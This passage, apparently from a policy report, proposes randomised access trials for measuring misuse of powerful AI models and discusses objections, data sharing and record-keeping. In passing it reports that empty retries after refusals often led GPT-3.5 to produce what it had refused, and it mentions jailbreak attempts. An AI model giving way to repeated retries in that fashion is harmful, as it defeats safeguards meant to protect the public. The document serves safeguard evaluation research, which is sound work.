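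Whether a user stays or leaves after a refusal does not show whether they are misusing the model. A user who leaves may have given up or taken the request to another model, and one who stays may be rewording an innocent question or trying to break the safeguards. In one collection of GPT-3.5 conversations, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, which made the model try again and often produce what it had just refused. Of the rest, 78% repeated or escalated the request. Because users often retry, a developer that randomises its filter should fix the setting for each account, not for each request.

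Chance refusals are also weaker evidence than a lottery. The numerical summary of a prompt may miss signs of an attempted jailbreak, and those signs could affect both whether the model refuses and what the user does next. The method also fails for the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, and its refusals were so predictable that few comparable answered prompts remained.

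### Objections to randomising access

Randomising access to a dangerous model can cause harm. Kireyev points out that a direct test of a refusal policy means answering risky requests that the policy would refuse, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues raise the same concern about leaving some Facebook users unmoderated. The designs above avoid most of this danger by randomising only among applicants and requests the developer would accept anyway. A random order changes who gets the model first, not how many people have it on a given date, and the developer can stop the release if the first group misuses the model. However, these designs can't measure what the rejected applicants would have done with access.

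Delay is a harder objection. Prost and colleagues argue that promising later access does not justify withholding something known to work. They require equipoise, which is real uncertainty about an intervention's effects, such as the size of its benefit or whether it works in practice. They think the best arguments for stepped-wedge trials are logistical and political. If a developer could safely admit all 40 organisations today, it should not make 30 of them wait for a study. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so even a short wait could use up much of the defenders' head start.

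But Anthropic was already making organisations wait. It admitted about 150 more in June while estimating that hundreds of thousands would need such tools. Randomising the order therefore loses only the benefit of serving the neediest first. Suppose 40 organisations are admitted ten at a time, and access prevents 3 incidents per period at each of the ten most exposed and 2 at each of the other 30. Over the three periods before all have access, admitting the most exposed first prevents 30 + 50 + 70 = 150 incidents, and random order prevents 135 on average. The developer could avoid this loss by admitting those ten immediately and randomising the rest, although the trial would then cover only 30 organisations.

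Companies may object that sharing the data would reveal their customers and how their filters work. Outside analysts rarely need customers' names, so they could work on the developer's own systems with records that use codes instead, and publish after a delay. Filter thresholds could stay confidential as long as a regulator or auditor can check them.

People may also try to exploit the release plan. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that malicious users could use a moderation experiment to post harmful content. The developer would limit what they could gain by keeping each account's setting secret and never randomising high-risk requests. In a lottery, it can allow only one entry per corporate group. In a scored programme, it can publish the criteria but wait until applications close to set the cut-off, based on the number of places, so that nobody knows which score to aim for.

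### A minimum record

Even a developer that randomises nothing can keep records that make a later study possible. Kembery and Reed propose that companies publish "Responsible Access Policies", which would commit them in advance to conditions for granting or revoking access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds advice on running and reporting experiments. A minimum record would contain:

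- Dated access changes for each unit. These include application, approval, first use, suspension and withdrawal, with the exact model version and safeguard settings. The guidelines recommend pinning the version, so that an update does not change the treatment halfway through a study.
- Selection criteria. The developer should save every applicant's score, evidence and reasons for the decision, including private warnings, before it knows the outcome. It should keep the same information on rejected applicants. For a lottery, it should also save the list of entrants and the method of the draw.
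- A log of other changes. This should cover filter updates, prices, rival releases, new laws and known police operations, with dates and the units each could affect. Unannounced changes to the developer's own filters matter most, because outsiders cannot reconstruct them.
- Outcome definitions fixed in advance. A dated document should state what counts as misuse, who records it, the follow-up period and the main analysis. The guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05. For the same 80% chance of detecting an effect, that takes about 70% more data, so the developer should settle the threshold before deciding how many units to include.
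- Data access for outside analysts. The original study of Chicago's police training reported large falls in complaints and use of force. Roth and Sant'Anna found a statistical error when they reanalysed the data, and the corrected study, which they wrote with the original researchers, showed no significant effect on complaints.
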